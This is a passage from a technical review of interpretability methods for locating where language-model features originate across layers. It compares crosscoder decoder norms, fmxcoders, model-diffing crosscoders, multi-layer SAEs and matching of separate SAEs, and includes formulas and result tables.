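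This doesn't settle the matter in favour of the square root, which preserves precursors just as faithfully. Extending a latent to another layer also adds very little to the square-root penalty. If a latent already has vectors of length 1 at nine layers, a tenth raises the square root from 3 to 3.16, while it raises the plain sum from 9 to 10. The difference also affects which latents form. Suppose one feature occupies nine early layers and another occupies nine late layers, both with length 1, and both fire on the same tokens. Under the plain sum, the penalty is 18 whether the dictionary uses two separate latents or a single latent that covers all 18 layers. Under the square root, the penalty is 6 for two latents and 4.2 for the merged one. The square root therefore directly rewards a merger that would hide a step of computation. The plain sum is neutral, so any pressure to merge under it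 comes from the limited number of latents in the dictionary.

Similarly, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that in crosscoders that compare two models, summing the norms separately encourages latents that belong to only one model, while a joint norm doesn't produce such latents. For locating features, the plain sum is probably the better choice because it at least allows latents with a narrow span to form, though it introduces a bias towards late onsets.

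Even the plain sum leaves narrow latents at a disadvantage. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a latent shared by two models incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the reconstruction error in both, so its net benefit is twice as large. When latents are scarce, training therefore favors shared ones, and an exclusive latent has to fire more often to be learned. In real models, they found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to respond to unrelated contexts. They reproduced the higher firing rate in a toy model when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features, and it disappeared when the dictionary was much larger.

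They did not test whether the same argument applies to layers, but if it does, the disadvantage would be far greater in an 18-layer crosscoder than in a two-model one. A feature present at all 18 layers offers up to 18 times the net benefit of a feature present at only one. The intermediate features of a multi-step circuit may be present at only a few layers, which would put them at this disadvantage.

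### One MLP's input and output

The norms are easiest to interpret in the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on a single MLP. This crosscoder reads only the MLP's input but reconstructs both the input and the output. For each latent, they computed the output side's share of the decoder norm, and the values formed three distinct groups. Some latents have nearly all their norm on the input side, so the feature is in the residual stream and the MLP writes almost nothing in response. Others have substantial norms on both sides. The rest have nearly all their norm on the output side, and Lindsey and colleagues call these newly computed.

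This design avoids several of the problems with profiles over the whole stream. The output decoder reconstructs the MLP's output directly, without subtracting one large vector from another. A feature carried over from earlier layers cannot be mistaken for a new one, because it bypasses the MLP through the residual connection and does not appear in the MLP's output. The encoder receives only the MLP's input, so later layers cannot affect whether a latent fires. Differences in scale between the input and output sides can shift latents in the middle group, but not latents whose decoder vector is zero on one side, because rescaling a zero vector leaves it at zero.

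It also lets a researcher investigate what a new feature was made from, using the same dot products of decoder and encoder vectors that connect transcoder latents. Lindsey and colleagues found one newly computed latent that fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its inputs were latents that each fire on one of these words in specific contexts. They report anecdotally that newly computed latents are often more abstract than their strongest inputs.

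The same kind of relative norm is now a standard measure in other comparisons. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses it to judge whether a latent belongs to one training checkpoint of a model or to both. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also obtained three groups in a toy model that they had built with shared and exclusive features, so the groups can reflect a real division. But the penalty can also partly create the groups, as Minder and colleagues found for a base model and its chat-tuned version. If that happens in the MLP crosscoder, some "newly computed" features were already faintly present in the input.

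Cases 2 and 3 remain indistinguishable even here. A crosscoder on the first writing layer's MLP would correctly classify the feature as newly computed in both cases. On the second layer's MLP, half of the feature would appear in the input and an equal amount in the output, so a crosscoder there would place the latent in the middle group whether or not that MLP used the half in its input.

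## Checking decoder norms against other measurements

A decoder-norm profile comes entirely from a crosscoder's weights. To judge it as evidence, we can compare it with measurements that use the network's activations or intervene on them. Few such comparisons exist for crosscoders that span layers, but there are more for crosscoders that span two models or different stages of one model's training. Those results apply only partly to layers, because the residual stream carries features from one layer to the next but not from one trained network to another.

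### Which layers drive a latent

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, compare the spread of a latent's decoder norms with the spread of the layers that its activation depends on. The first quantity is *norm coherence*, the sum of the latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them:

$$c^{\mathrm{n}}_i = \frac{\sum_{l} \|d_i^{l}\|}{\max_k \|d_i^{k}\|} = \sum_l \rho_i^{l}.$$

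This equals the sum of the rescaled profile $\rho_i^l$ over layers. For a crosscoder on $L$ layers, the sum ranges from 1, when a single layer has all the norm, to $L$, when all the norms are equal.

The second quantity, *functional coherence*, concerns the encoder. Take the vectors that the network produced for one token at all $L$ layers, replace the vector for layer $l$ with zeros, and run the encoder again on the altered set, written $M_l(x)$. The average relative change in the latent's activation is

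$$S_i^{l} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\big|f_i(x) - f_i(M_l(x))\big|}{f_i(x) + \epsilon}\right], \qquad c^{\mathrm{f}}_i = \frac{\sum_l S_i^{l}}{\max_k S_i^{k}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ and prevents division by zero. The average makes sense only over tokens on which the latent was active to begin with. If zeroing a layer switched a silent latent on, that one token would contribute a term of the order of $10^{8}$.

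The encoder sums a separate term for each layer. If $e_i^l$ is the latent's encoder vector at layer $l$, then zeroing that layer changes the latent's activation by exactly $e_i^l \cdot x^l$, as long as the latent stays active. $S_i^l$ is therefore roughly the layer's share of the activation.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on GPT2-Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma2-2B. Each crosscoder covered the residual stream after eight consecutive middle layers, such as layers 8 to 15 of the 24 in Pythia-410M. They enforced sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch (here an average of 64 per token) and sets the rest to zero. On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2. A typical latent therefore had decoder vectors of similar length at all eight layers, although one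 or two layers accounted for most of its activation.

A functional coherence of exactly 2 needs careful interpretation, because a latent that loses 70 per cent of its activation without one layer, and 10 per cent without each of the other seven, also has that value. A threshold can also change the functional coherence while the encoder weights stay the same. Suppose a latent's readings from the eight layers are 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. With no threshold, its functional coherence is 8/3, or about 2.7. If the latent fires only when the total exceeds 7.5, removing any one of the six contributing layers silences it, and the functional coherence rises to 6.

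Zeroing a layer removes its average activation as well as the part that varies from token to token. Suppose one layer adds 5 to a latent on every token and the encoder's bias subtracts 5. The layer contains no information about the feature, but zeroing it would turn the latent off whenever its activation is below 5. Replacing the layer's activations with their average, instead of with zeros, would avoid this. None of these complications seems large enough to close a gap between 7 and 2, but they make functional coherence only a rough guide for any individual latent.

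### Making the encoder read more layers

Demou and colleagues trace the low functional coherence to two properties of the standard design. A crosscoder learns separate weights for each layer, and its loss scores each layer separately, so nothing ties a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at the next. The loss also does not depend on how many layers the encoder reads, so a latent can rely on one layer without penalty. The proposed replacement, the *fmxcoder* (factorised masked crosscoder), changes both properties.

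Factorisation addresses the separate weights. The encoder weights form a three-way array, indexed by the dimension $j$ of the residual stream, the latent $i$ and the layer $l$. The fmxcoder computes each entry from three smaller matrices:

$$E_{j,i,l} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\, B_i\, C_l\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The decoder has the same structure with its own matrices. Every latent uses the same $C_l$ for layer $l$, and every layer uses the same $B_i$ for latent $i$. So when training adjusts $B_i$ to improve a latent's reading of one layer, its readings of the other layers change too.

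The constraint is fairly loose, because Demou and colleagues chose the matrix sizes to match the parameter count of a standard crosscoder. On Pythia-410M, each latent has a matrix $B_i$ with $302 \times 27 = 8{,}154$ entries, compared with $1{,}024 \times 8 = 8{,}192$ encoder weights for a latent in the standard design. Factorisation therefore probably works mainly by linking the updates at different layers, and less by ruling out particular sets of weights.

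Layer masking addresses the reliance on single layers. For each training token, it sets each layer's vector to zero with probability $p$, and the crosscoder must still reconstruct all the original vectors. With eight layers and $p = 0.05$, about a third of tokens lose at least one layer, since $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$. A latent that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is zeroed.

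On Pythia-410M, masking and factorising the crosscoder together roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither change did so alone. Functional coherence stayed at about 2 for a standard crosscoder with masking, and between 1.5 and 2.1 for factorised crosscoders without masking, even with an eighth of the parameters.

Demou and colleagues also tested how useful the latents were for classifying text, for example by topic or language. For each of six tasks, the test picks the single latent that best separates the classes and gives it an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. These are the averages over the six tasks:

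| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised, no masking | Factorised, $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder does much worse than the SAEs on three of the four models and slightly better on GPT2-Small. The factorised versions do better than both on all four. Their reconstruction error is also 25 to 50 per cent lower than the standard crosscoder's, although on Gemma2-2B it is still higher than the SAEs' (about 2.0 against 1.6).

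Masking, however, lowers the F1 score on every model. In a sweep on Pythia-410M, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 increased functional coherence from about 2 to about 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points, with little change in reconstruction error. The best latents for classification thus came from crosscoders with a functional coherence of about 2. Reading mainly from one or two layers can't fully explain why the standard crosscoder's latents perform poorly, because the unmasked factorised latents also read mainly from one or two layers and perform far better.

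A further test used the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the tokens that activate a latent most strongly share a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as punctuation. On Gemma2-2B, the number of latents whose tokens were judged to share a meaning rose from 405 in the standard crosscoder to 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder. The smallest increase was on Pythia-1.4B, from 399 to 1,195. The comparison leaves out the unmasked fmxcoder, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from masking. Demou and colleagues caution that inexpensive judges don't always make this distinction reliably.

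One latent fires on US states and cities and has a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector has 1.0, although their norm coherences are similar at 6.7 and 5.8. Both latents, and all the others in the same table, come from the masked fmxcoder trained on Gemma2-2B, so they don't establish that functional coherence would separate concepts from surface patterns in a standard crosscoder. For the main results, Demou and colleagues trained each variant only once per model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity rule, and always on eight middle layers.

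### Reading a feature and locating its origin

Functional coherence measures what the encoder reads, and the zeroing happens after the network has finished running. If we zero the vector for layer 9, the vector for layer 10 still contains everything layer 9 wrote, so the measure can't show whether layer 10 depended on layer 9.

The digit detector is a good example. Whether a token is a digit follows from the token itself, so the information is already in the token embedding, before the first of the eight covered layers. Yet the latent depends on only one of those layers, which must be where the encoder reads the feature rather than where the feature originated.

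The measure can even give a higher score to a feature computed in one layer than to a feature computed across three. Suppose layer 8 computes a feature and the stream carries it unchanged to layer 15. An encoder that reads it equally at all eight layers gives a functional coherence of 8. Now suppose layers 8, 9 and 10 each write a third of the feature. The stream after layer 10 contains the complete feature, so an encoder can read it there and ignore the other layers, which gives a functional coherence of 1.

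Layer masking pushes latents for carried features towards the first of these results. Let a feature have strength $t$ at every layer, and let the encoder give layer $l$ the weight $w_l$, with weights that sum to 1. If we ignore the sparsity rule, random masking makes the encoder's total reading fluctuate with variance

$$p(1-p)\,t^2 \sum_l w_l^2.$$

With $p = 0.05$, the variance is $0.0475\,t^2$ if all the weight is on one layer and $0.0059\,t^2$ if the weights are equal across eight layers. Spreading the weight reduces the error, and this is easiest for a feature that is equally present in every layer, as a persistent feature is. The latent for US states and cities is what we would expect if Gemma2-2B computed the feature before the covered layers and then carried it through all eight. Higher functional coherence isn't evidence of cross-layer computation, though it may well be desirable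 in a dictionary.

The readings do give an upper bound on the layer where a feature is computed. If a latent depends only on layer 12, the stream at layer 12 contains enough to determine when the latent fires, so the network has computed the feature, or at least something that coincides with it, by that layer. Decoder vectors at earlier layers are then less reliable evidence of the feature, because nothing at those layers helped to activate the latent, and the vectors may only reconstruct a precursor. An early onset is more credible if the encoder also depends on the early layers, and more credible still if it doesn't need the later ones.

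### Flat norms and peaked profiles

The norms on Pythia-410M are even, whereas most of the 18-layer profiles of Lindsey and colleagues peak at one layer and weaken on both sides. The number of layers may account for some of the difference. For example, if a norm peaks at layer 9 of an 18-layer model and falls by 6 per cent a layer on each side, it drops to 57 per cent of its maximum by the last layer, which is a visible peak in a plot. The same rate of decline in an eight-layer window, with the peak at the fourth layer, gives a norm coherence of 7.1. Steeper profiles would still stand out in such a window, so the number of layers can't be the only reason.

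The sparsity rule probably matters too. The summed penalty of Lindsey and colleagues shrinks faint decoder vectors to zero, whereas BatchTopK doesn't directly penalise the norms, so each decoder vector can match the average content of the stream on the tokens where the latent is active. The vectors for a feature's weak precursors and fading remnants then keep their full length. The scaling of the activations could have a similar effect. If the fmxcoder experiments trained on activations in the network's own units, a feature that persists unchanged would have the same decoder norm at every layer. With the layer-by-layer normalisation of Lindsey and colleagues, its norm would decline as the stream grows.

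The small dictionary may add to this. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that when latents are scarce, training favors using them for shared features, and 16,384 latents is far fewer than the roughly 250,000 they used to compare two models. The standard crosscoders may also have trained poorly. On Gemma2-2B, their reconstruction error was about twice that of the per-layer SAEs, whereas Lindsey and colleagues reported that their crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. The gap between the two coherence measures might therefore be smaller in a larger or better-trained crosscoder.

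The two studies differ in all these conditions at once, so comparing them can't show which condition matters. Demou and colleagues list full-depth crosscoders and other sparsity rules as untested. One could check directly by training crosscoders on every layer of one model, once with each sparsity rule, and computing both measures. Until someone does this, we shouldn't assume that the average of about 2, which comes from one family of crosscoders on eight layers, applies to the 18-layer crosscoder.

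### Two models in place of two layers

Researchers have checked decoder norms more closely in crosscoders that compare two models. Minder and colleagues trained one on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version, giving each latent one decoder vector for the base model and one for the chat model. A base vector close to zero suggests that chat-tuning introduced the latent. With a penalty on the summed norms (an L1 penalty), 3,176 latents qualified as "chat-only" by this standard, but most failed a closer test.

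They identify two ways this happens. In *complete shrinkage*, the feature is present more weakly in the base model, and the penalty reduces the latent's base vector to zero, which leaves the feature in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model. In *latent decoupling*, the feature is also present in the base model, but other latents reconstruct it there. The penalty does not discourage this, just as it does not discourage splitting a latent across layers. They sometimes found a chat-only and a base-only latent with exactly the same direction.

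Their test, *latent scaling*, ignores the base decoder vector and asks how much of the latent is in the base model's activations $h^{\mathrm{base}}$. It finds the multiple of the chat vector that fits them best:

$$\beta_i^{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\| \beta\, f_i(x)\, d_i^{\mathrm{chat}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) \big\|^2.$$

Dividing the base model's fitted value by the chat model's gives a ratio near 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Repeating the fit on the reconstruction error alone detects shrinkage, because the missing part of a shrunken latent's contribution ends up in the error. To detect decoupling, the fit is repeated on the reconstruction alone. For the L1 crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of many chat-only latents overlapped with those of latents that the two models clearly share, and some error ratios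 reached about 0.5.

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, and both problems nearly disappeared. They also tested the norms causally by adding the chat-side contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, running the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring how much the output still differed from the chat model's normal output. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific by decoder norm closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the most chat-specific norms did no better than the rest.

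This is compatible with the fmxcoder results, even though those crosscoders also used BatchTopK and their decoder norms were a poor guide to the encoder. The two studies test different claims. Minder and colleagues found that a decoder norm can correctly indicate whether a feature is present in a model and affects its behaviour, while Demou and colleagues found that it doesn't indicate which activations the encoder reads. Neither result identifies the layer that computed a feature.

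Shrinkage should carry over to depth, because the same calculation applies whether the decoder vectors belong to models or layers. In the earlier example, layer 4 writes a feature with strength 0.1, layer 8 amplifies it to 1, and an L1 penalty removes the decoder vector at layer 4. Fitting the layer-8 direction to the crosscoder's error at layer 4 would recover the missing 0.1. Decoupling should also carry over, and it would also make the onset appear too late. However, latent scaling assumes that the feature has the same direction at both layers. In the 18-layer crosscoder, directions drifted with depth, so a low value could mean that the feature is absent or that its direction has changed. The method would be safest between neighbouring layers. It would help with onsets that are too late but not with ones that are too early, since a precursor along the same direction would also give a positive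 fit.

The remedy, BatchTopK, limits the number of active latents regardless of how many layers each one covers. On a given token, one latent that spans 18 layers counts as one towards the limit, while two latents that span nine layers each count as two in total. The limit therefore discourages decoupling, which is desirable when the same feature exists in two models. But if an intermediate feature and its successor fire on the same tokens, the limit also favours merging them into one latent, which removes the step between them from the dictionary. BatchTopK could therefore make norms a better measure of presence across depth while making multi-step circuits harder to see, though the experiments on two models don't test this.

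A toy model from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggests when such mergers would fail to form. They gave two simulated models a common pool of features and varied how often each feature was active in both at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once ended up with a separate latent for each model. By analogy, if a feature is active in an early layer on only some of the inputs that activate it in a later layer, a crosscoder might use one latent for the early layers and another for the late ones. A late onset would then reflect a change in which tokens carry the feature, even though the feature was partly available before. Minder and colleagues mention a related limitation of their method, which can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

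### Decoder norms as dates in training

Decoder norms are used most directly to determine when a feature appears in studies of training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M, saved throughout its training, and did the same for Pythia-6.9B. Each latent has one decoder vector per snapshot, always for the same middle layer, so its norm profile runs along training time, and an onset is the stage at which the network acquired the feature.

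Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present from the random initialisation, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which fire when a token recurs and help predict what followed it last time, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues point out that this order agrees with earlier evidence that the induction mechanism depends on attention to previous tokens, which gives some reason to trust at least the order of the onsets.

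They also checked the norms by training a linear classifier, or *probe*, for each latent in a small crosscoder and each snapshot. The probe predicted from that snapshot's activations whether the latent was active, and it should make few errors where the feature is strongly present. Across snapshots, the correlation between a latent's decoder norm and its probe error averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 between latents. The norm was a good measure of how easily the probe could read the latent's activity from a snapshot. The labels came from the crosscoder's own activations, so the check does not establish that the latent corresponds to a real feature.

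The norm profile needs this kind of validation, but the result means something different when the decoders index layers instead of training snapshots. The snapshot at step 5,000 processes each text from the beginning and receives no activations from the snapshot at step 1,000. If a feature is readable at some layer of the later snapshot, that snapshot computed it at that layer or below. The first snapshot with a high norm is therefore a reasonable estimate of when the network learned to compute the feature. Layers are not independent in this way. A probe at layer 12 would do equally well whether layer 12 computed the feature or the residual stream carried it there from an earlier layer.

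The same test would still be worth running across layers, to see whether decoder norms measure a feature's presence as well there as they do over training. It would not correct for precursors, because a precursor that lets a probe do better than chance also gives the latent a decoder vector. The probe and the norm would then agree, but both would place the feature at too early a layer.

Ge and colleagues argue that putting unrelated features into one latent would make a crosscoder's reconstruction worse, because features with different activation patterns would interfere with each other. The argument is sound for such features, but it doesn't rule out merging two features that fire on the same tokens, which is the main danger in a multi-step circuit. In their own data, many latents turned so sharply around step 1,000 that their directions before and after were almost at right angles. The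 shared activation pattern doesn't prove that such a latent kept the same meaning after the turn.

### Adding a causal measure

A feature can be present without affecting the task being studied, so *Crosscoding Through Time* supplements the relative decoder norm with a measure of causal effect. The study covers checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters, and most of its tasks test whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. The relative norm can't identify the latents that matter for agreement, because it compares every latent in the dictionary regardless of what the latent does.

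The *indirect effect* of a latent at a checkpoint is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form when the latent's activation is set to zero there. For two checkpoints, the *relative indirect effect* is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_2}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_1}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_2}|},$$

which is 0 if the latent matters only at checkpoint $c_1$ and 1 if it matters only at $c_2$. To avoid a separate run for every latent, the study estimates each effect from gradients at ten points between the latent's normal activation and zero, a method called integrated gradients. It acknowledges that such estimates don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

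To test the two measures, the study removed the ten most important latents for each task, one at a time, and compared the damage at the two checkpoints. The relative indirect effect, which is the causal measure, had an average rank correlation with the measured damage of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, while the relative decoder norm averaged 0.787 and 0.843. The norm's worst result was 0.316, for one agreement task between two early Pythia checkpoints, where the causal measure reached 0.934. But the norm did better for the OLMo checkpoints after 4 billion and 33 billion training tokens, averaging 0.941 against the causal measure's 0.915. The comparison somewhat favours the causal measure, because that measure approximates the ablations used to judge it and the study had also used it to choose the latents.

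Based on these numbers, decoder norms often appear to track causal importance but can fail badly in particular cases, so they are worth checking for any latent that matters to an argument. But computing a relative indirect effect over layers would not identify the layer where a feature originates. Ablations at two checkpoints are independent because removing a latent from one network has no effect on the other, whereas removing a feature from the stream at layer 8 also removes it from every later layer that would have received it.

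Suppose layer 8 writes a feature, and layers 10 and 14 each use it to add one unit of evidence for the correct answer. Removing the feature from the residual stream after layer 8 or 9 reduces the evidence by two units. Removing it after any of layers 10 to 13 reduces the evidence by one unit, and removing it after layer 14 has no effect. The effect shrinks at layers 10 and 14, so these drops identify the layers that use the feature. The effect begins at layer 8 only if the latent's decoder vectors are zero at earlier layers. If the latent also includes a precursor at layer 3 that layer 8 needs, removing the precursor prevents layer 8 from writing the feature, and the effect begins at layer 3. A causal measure on the whole stream can therefore reproduce the early onset seen in the decoder norms. Distinguishing layer 3 from layer 8 requires intervening on what layer 8 itself adds.

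## Keeping a separate activation for each layer

A crosscoder latent has the same profile across layers on every token, scaled up or down by its activation, so it cannot represent a feature that the network computes early on one prompt and late on another. Dictionaries that compute a separate activation at each layer can represent such a feature, but they need another way to match the activations that belong to it.

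### One profile for every token

Suppose an 18-layer model represents the feature "names a US state" with strength 1, always along the same direction. The feature is present from layer 5 onwards on tokens such as "Ohio", but only from layer 12 on tokens such as "Washington", which is also a city and a surname and so takes more context to interpret. The two kinds of token are equally common, and we can ignore the sparsity penalty.

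If the latent has activation 1 on all these tokens, the best decoder vector at each layer has the feature's average strength there. The profile is 0 up to layer 4, 0.5 from layer 5 to layer 11, and 1 from layer 12. At these seven middle layers, the reconstruction lacks half of the feature on "Ohio", and on "Washington" it includes half of a feature that the network hasn't computed yet. Letting the activation vary reduces the error only from 17 to 13 per cent of the total squared length. The best solution makes the activation 1.62 times as large on "Ohio" as on "Washington", which gives a rescaled profile of 0.62 at the middle layers and 1 from layer 12.

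The onset now depends on the training text. With the activation fixed at 1, the profile between layers 5 and 11 equals the proportion of tokens that resemble "Ohio". With a threshold of 0.5, the onset is at layer 5 if that proportion is 60 per cent and at layer 12 if it is 40 per cent, although the network processes each word the same way in both cases.

A network in which layer 5 writes half of the feature on every token and layer 12 adds the rest would also produce a profile of 0.5 and then 1. The reconstruction errors would distinguish the two cases, because the latent fits every token exactly in this network, while with the mixture the error at layers 5 to 11 along the feature's direction is +0.5 on "Ohio" and −0.5 on "Washington". These errors are worth checking token by token before interpreting a gradual rise as a sign that the feature is built over several layers.

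A crosscoder with spare latents could avoid the blend by learning a separate latent for each of the two kinds of token, since an acausal encoder can distinguish them at layers 5 to 11. Each profile would then be correct, but the feature would be split between two latents that start at different layers, and nothing in the dictionary would link them.

### One dictionary, applied to each layer separately

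The idea of fitting one dictionary to activations from every layer comes from Yun, Chen and colleagues' *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They modelled each word's vector, whatever its layer, as a sparse sum of elements from a shared list, which they learned by an iterative method called non-negative sparse coding. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with first showing that shallow layers capture low-level features and deeper layers capture higher-level patterns.

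Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, applied the same idea with a sparse autoencoder. A *multi-layer SAE* is an ordinary SAE that treats the residual stream vector at each layer as a separate training example:

$$h^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{l} - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h^{l} + b.$$

TopK works like BatchTopK, except that it keeps the $k$ largest values for each vector separately. The weights have no layer index, but the activations do, so a latent can switch on at layer 5 for one token and at layer 12 for another.

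Lawson and colleagues first used a single set of activations to describe the concatenated vectors of all layers, much as an acausal crosscoder does. They abandoned this design because they could not plot a latent's activation across layers. They also doubted that the same activations should describe both an early vector, which mostly represents the token itself, and a late one, which may represent complex properties of the context. However, they think the concatenated version may be better at capturing cross-layer superposition.

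They trained multi-layer SAEs mainly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and also on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. By default, the dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and 32 latents were active for each token at each layer. On the Pythia models, these SAEs left 8 to 11 per cent of the variance unexplained, which is comparable to single-layer SAEs. The fit was worse on Gemma (21 per cent) and Llama (30 per cent).

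### How far a latent's activity spreads

To measure how a latent's activity is distributed over depth, Lawson and colleagues turn its activations on a token into proportions. For latent $j$ on token $t$, layer $l$ receives the share

$$P(L = l \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_t^{l})}{\sum_k h_j(x_t^{k})}.$$

The variance of the layer index $L$ under this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. Over a dataset of 10 million tokens, the average latent's variance was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance for all latents together. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its variance over the whole dataset.

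In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over depth, the total variance would be about 48. A latent with 70 per cent of that variance has a standard deviation of 5.8 layers over the dataset, but only 0.6 to 1.8 layers on a typical token. It can therefore be active at almost any layer, but on any one token it is usually active at only a few.

The numbers don't fit Lawson and colleagues' expectation that latents would switch on at some layer and stay on, even if the onset layer varies as widely as possible. If a latent in a 24-layer model were equally likely to switch on at any layer and then kept a constant activation to the end, the single-token variance would average 59 per cent of the dataset-wide variance, far more than 10 per cent.

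In the multi-layer SAEs, 90 to 99 per cent of the variance in the layer at which a latent is active comes from differences between tokens in its average layer. For a crosscoder latent, this share would be zero, because its contributions have the same distribution over layers on every token. If the SAE latents represent features faithfully, a fixed distribution over layers describes most of those features poorly, and a broad distribution may be an average over many narrow ones.

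That condition may not hold. The dictionary has a limited number of directions to cover every layer, so the latent might represent different features at different depths. If its direction meant one thing at layer 3 and something unrelated at layer 15, the latent would fire on different tokens at the two layers. Its activity would then be spread across many layers over the whole dataset but few on any one token. Comparing the texts that activate a latent at early and late layers would show how often this happens. The TopK rule could also make a latent active at fewer layers, because a feature that persists drops out of the code when 32 others exceed it.

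### When a feature changes direction

A multi-layer SAE lets a latent be active at different layers but requires its direction to stay the same. Suppose a feature of strength 1 turns by 60 degrees between two layers. A latent aligned with the old direction then registers only half of the feature's strength, while a latent aligned with the new direction registers all of it and is likely to take over. The dictionary then contains two latents for one feature, and the second seems to mark a new feature. This could be common, since many of the decoder directions in Lindsey and colleagues' 18-layer crosscoder drift with depth.

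Rotation would explain why latents are active at only a few layers on any single token, but not why they are active across a wide range of layers over the dataset. If a feature rotated at the same layers on every token, each of its latents would always be active at the same few layers, and both variances would be small. The large differences between tokens require either timing that varies from token to token or latents that represent several features.

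To reduce the effect of rotation, Lawson and colleagues also used the *tuned lens*, a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates. They applied these maps before encoding and reversed them after decoding. Single-token activity became somewhat more spread out, but the dataset-wide figure fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, and the overall pattern remained similar. The coordinate changes these maps capture are therefore not the main reason the activity is short. However, the maps are trained to recover the model's final predictions, so they may not align each feature across layers.

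Lawson and colleagues checked for duplicate latents by looking for pairs with similar decoder directions, and found few more such pairs than among random vectors. This makes it unlikely that two latents represent the same feature at different layers while pointing in almost the same direction. But the check can't detect duplicates of a feature whose direction changes between layers, because their decoder directions are dissimilar.

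### Matching separate dictionaries

Training a separate SAE at each layer removes both restrictions. Each layer has its own latents, so a feature can appear at any layer on any token, and its direction can change between layers. Researchers then have to find the links between layers. Lindsey and colleagues note that clustering SAE latents by the similarity of their activations could in theory produce the same consolidation as a crosscoder, but that randomness in SAE training makes this difficult.

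Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match latents using only the SAE weights. Their method, SAE Match, pairs every latent at one layer with exactly one latent at another, choosing the pairs that minimise the total squared distance between their weights. For the decoders alone, this means finding the permutation $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big\| \theta_i^{A} d_i^{A} - \theta_{P(i)}^{B} d_{P(i)}^{B} \big\|^2.$$

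Here $\theta_i$ is the threshold that latent $i$ must exceed to become active. Multiplying each decoder vector by its threshold, called *folding*, restores differences in scale because the thresholds tend to grow with the norm of the residual stream.

They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B by asking a language model whether the written descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. In the early layers, almost no pairs did. The proportion began to rise only after layer 10, and similarity to a starting layer remained significant for about five layers. They attribute the early failures mainly to large differences in L0, the average number of active latents per token, between neighbouring SAEs. For example, L0 falls from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rises to 125 at layer 4. Choosing SAEs with more similar L0 values improved how well the matched latents predicted the next layer's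 activations, so part of the apparent rapid change in the early layers came from the choice of SAEs.

One-to-one matching also pairs every latent with another, even if no good match exists. Identifying a new feature therefore requires a rule for which matches are too poor to count. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) proposed such a rule. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, the method finds the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity to the latent's own in each of three other SAEs, which cover the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and its attention output.

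| Similarity to previous stream | Similarity to MLP or attention output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | translated from the previous layer |
| high | high | processed by the layer |
| low | high | newborn at the layer |
| low | low | unexplained by similarity |

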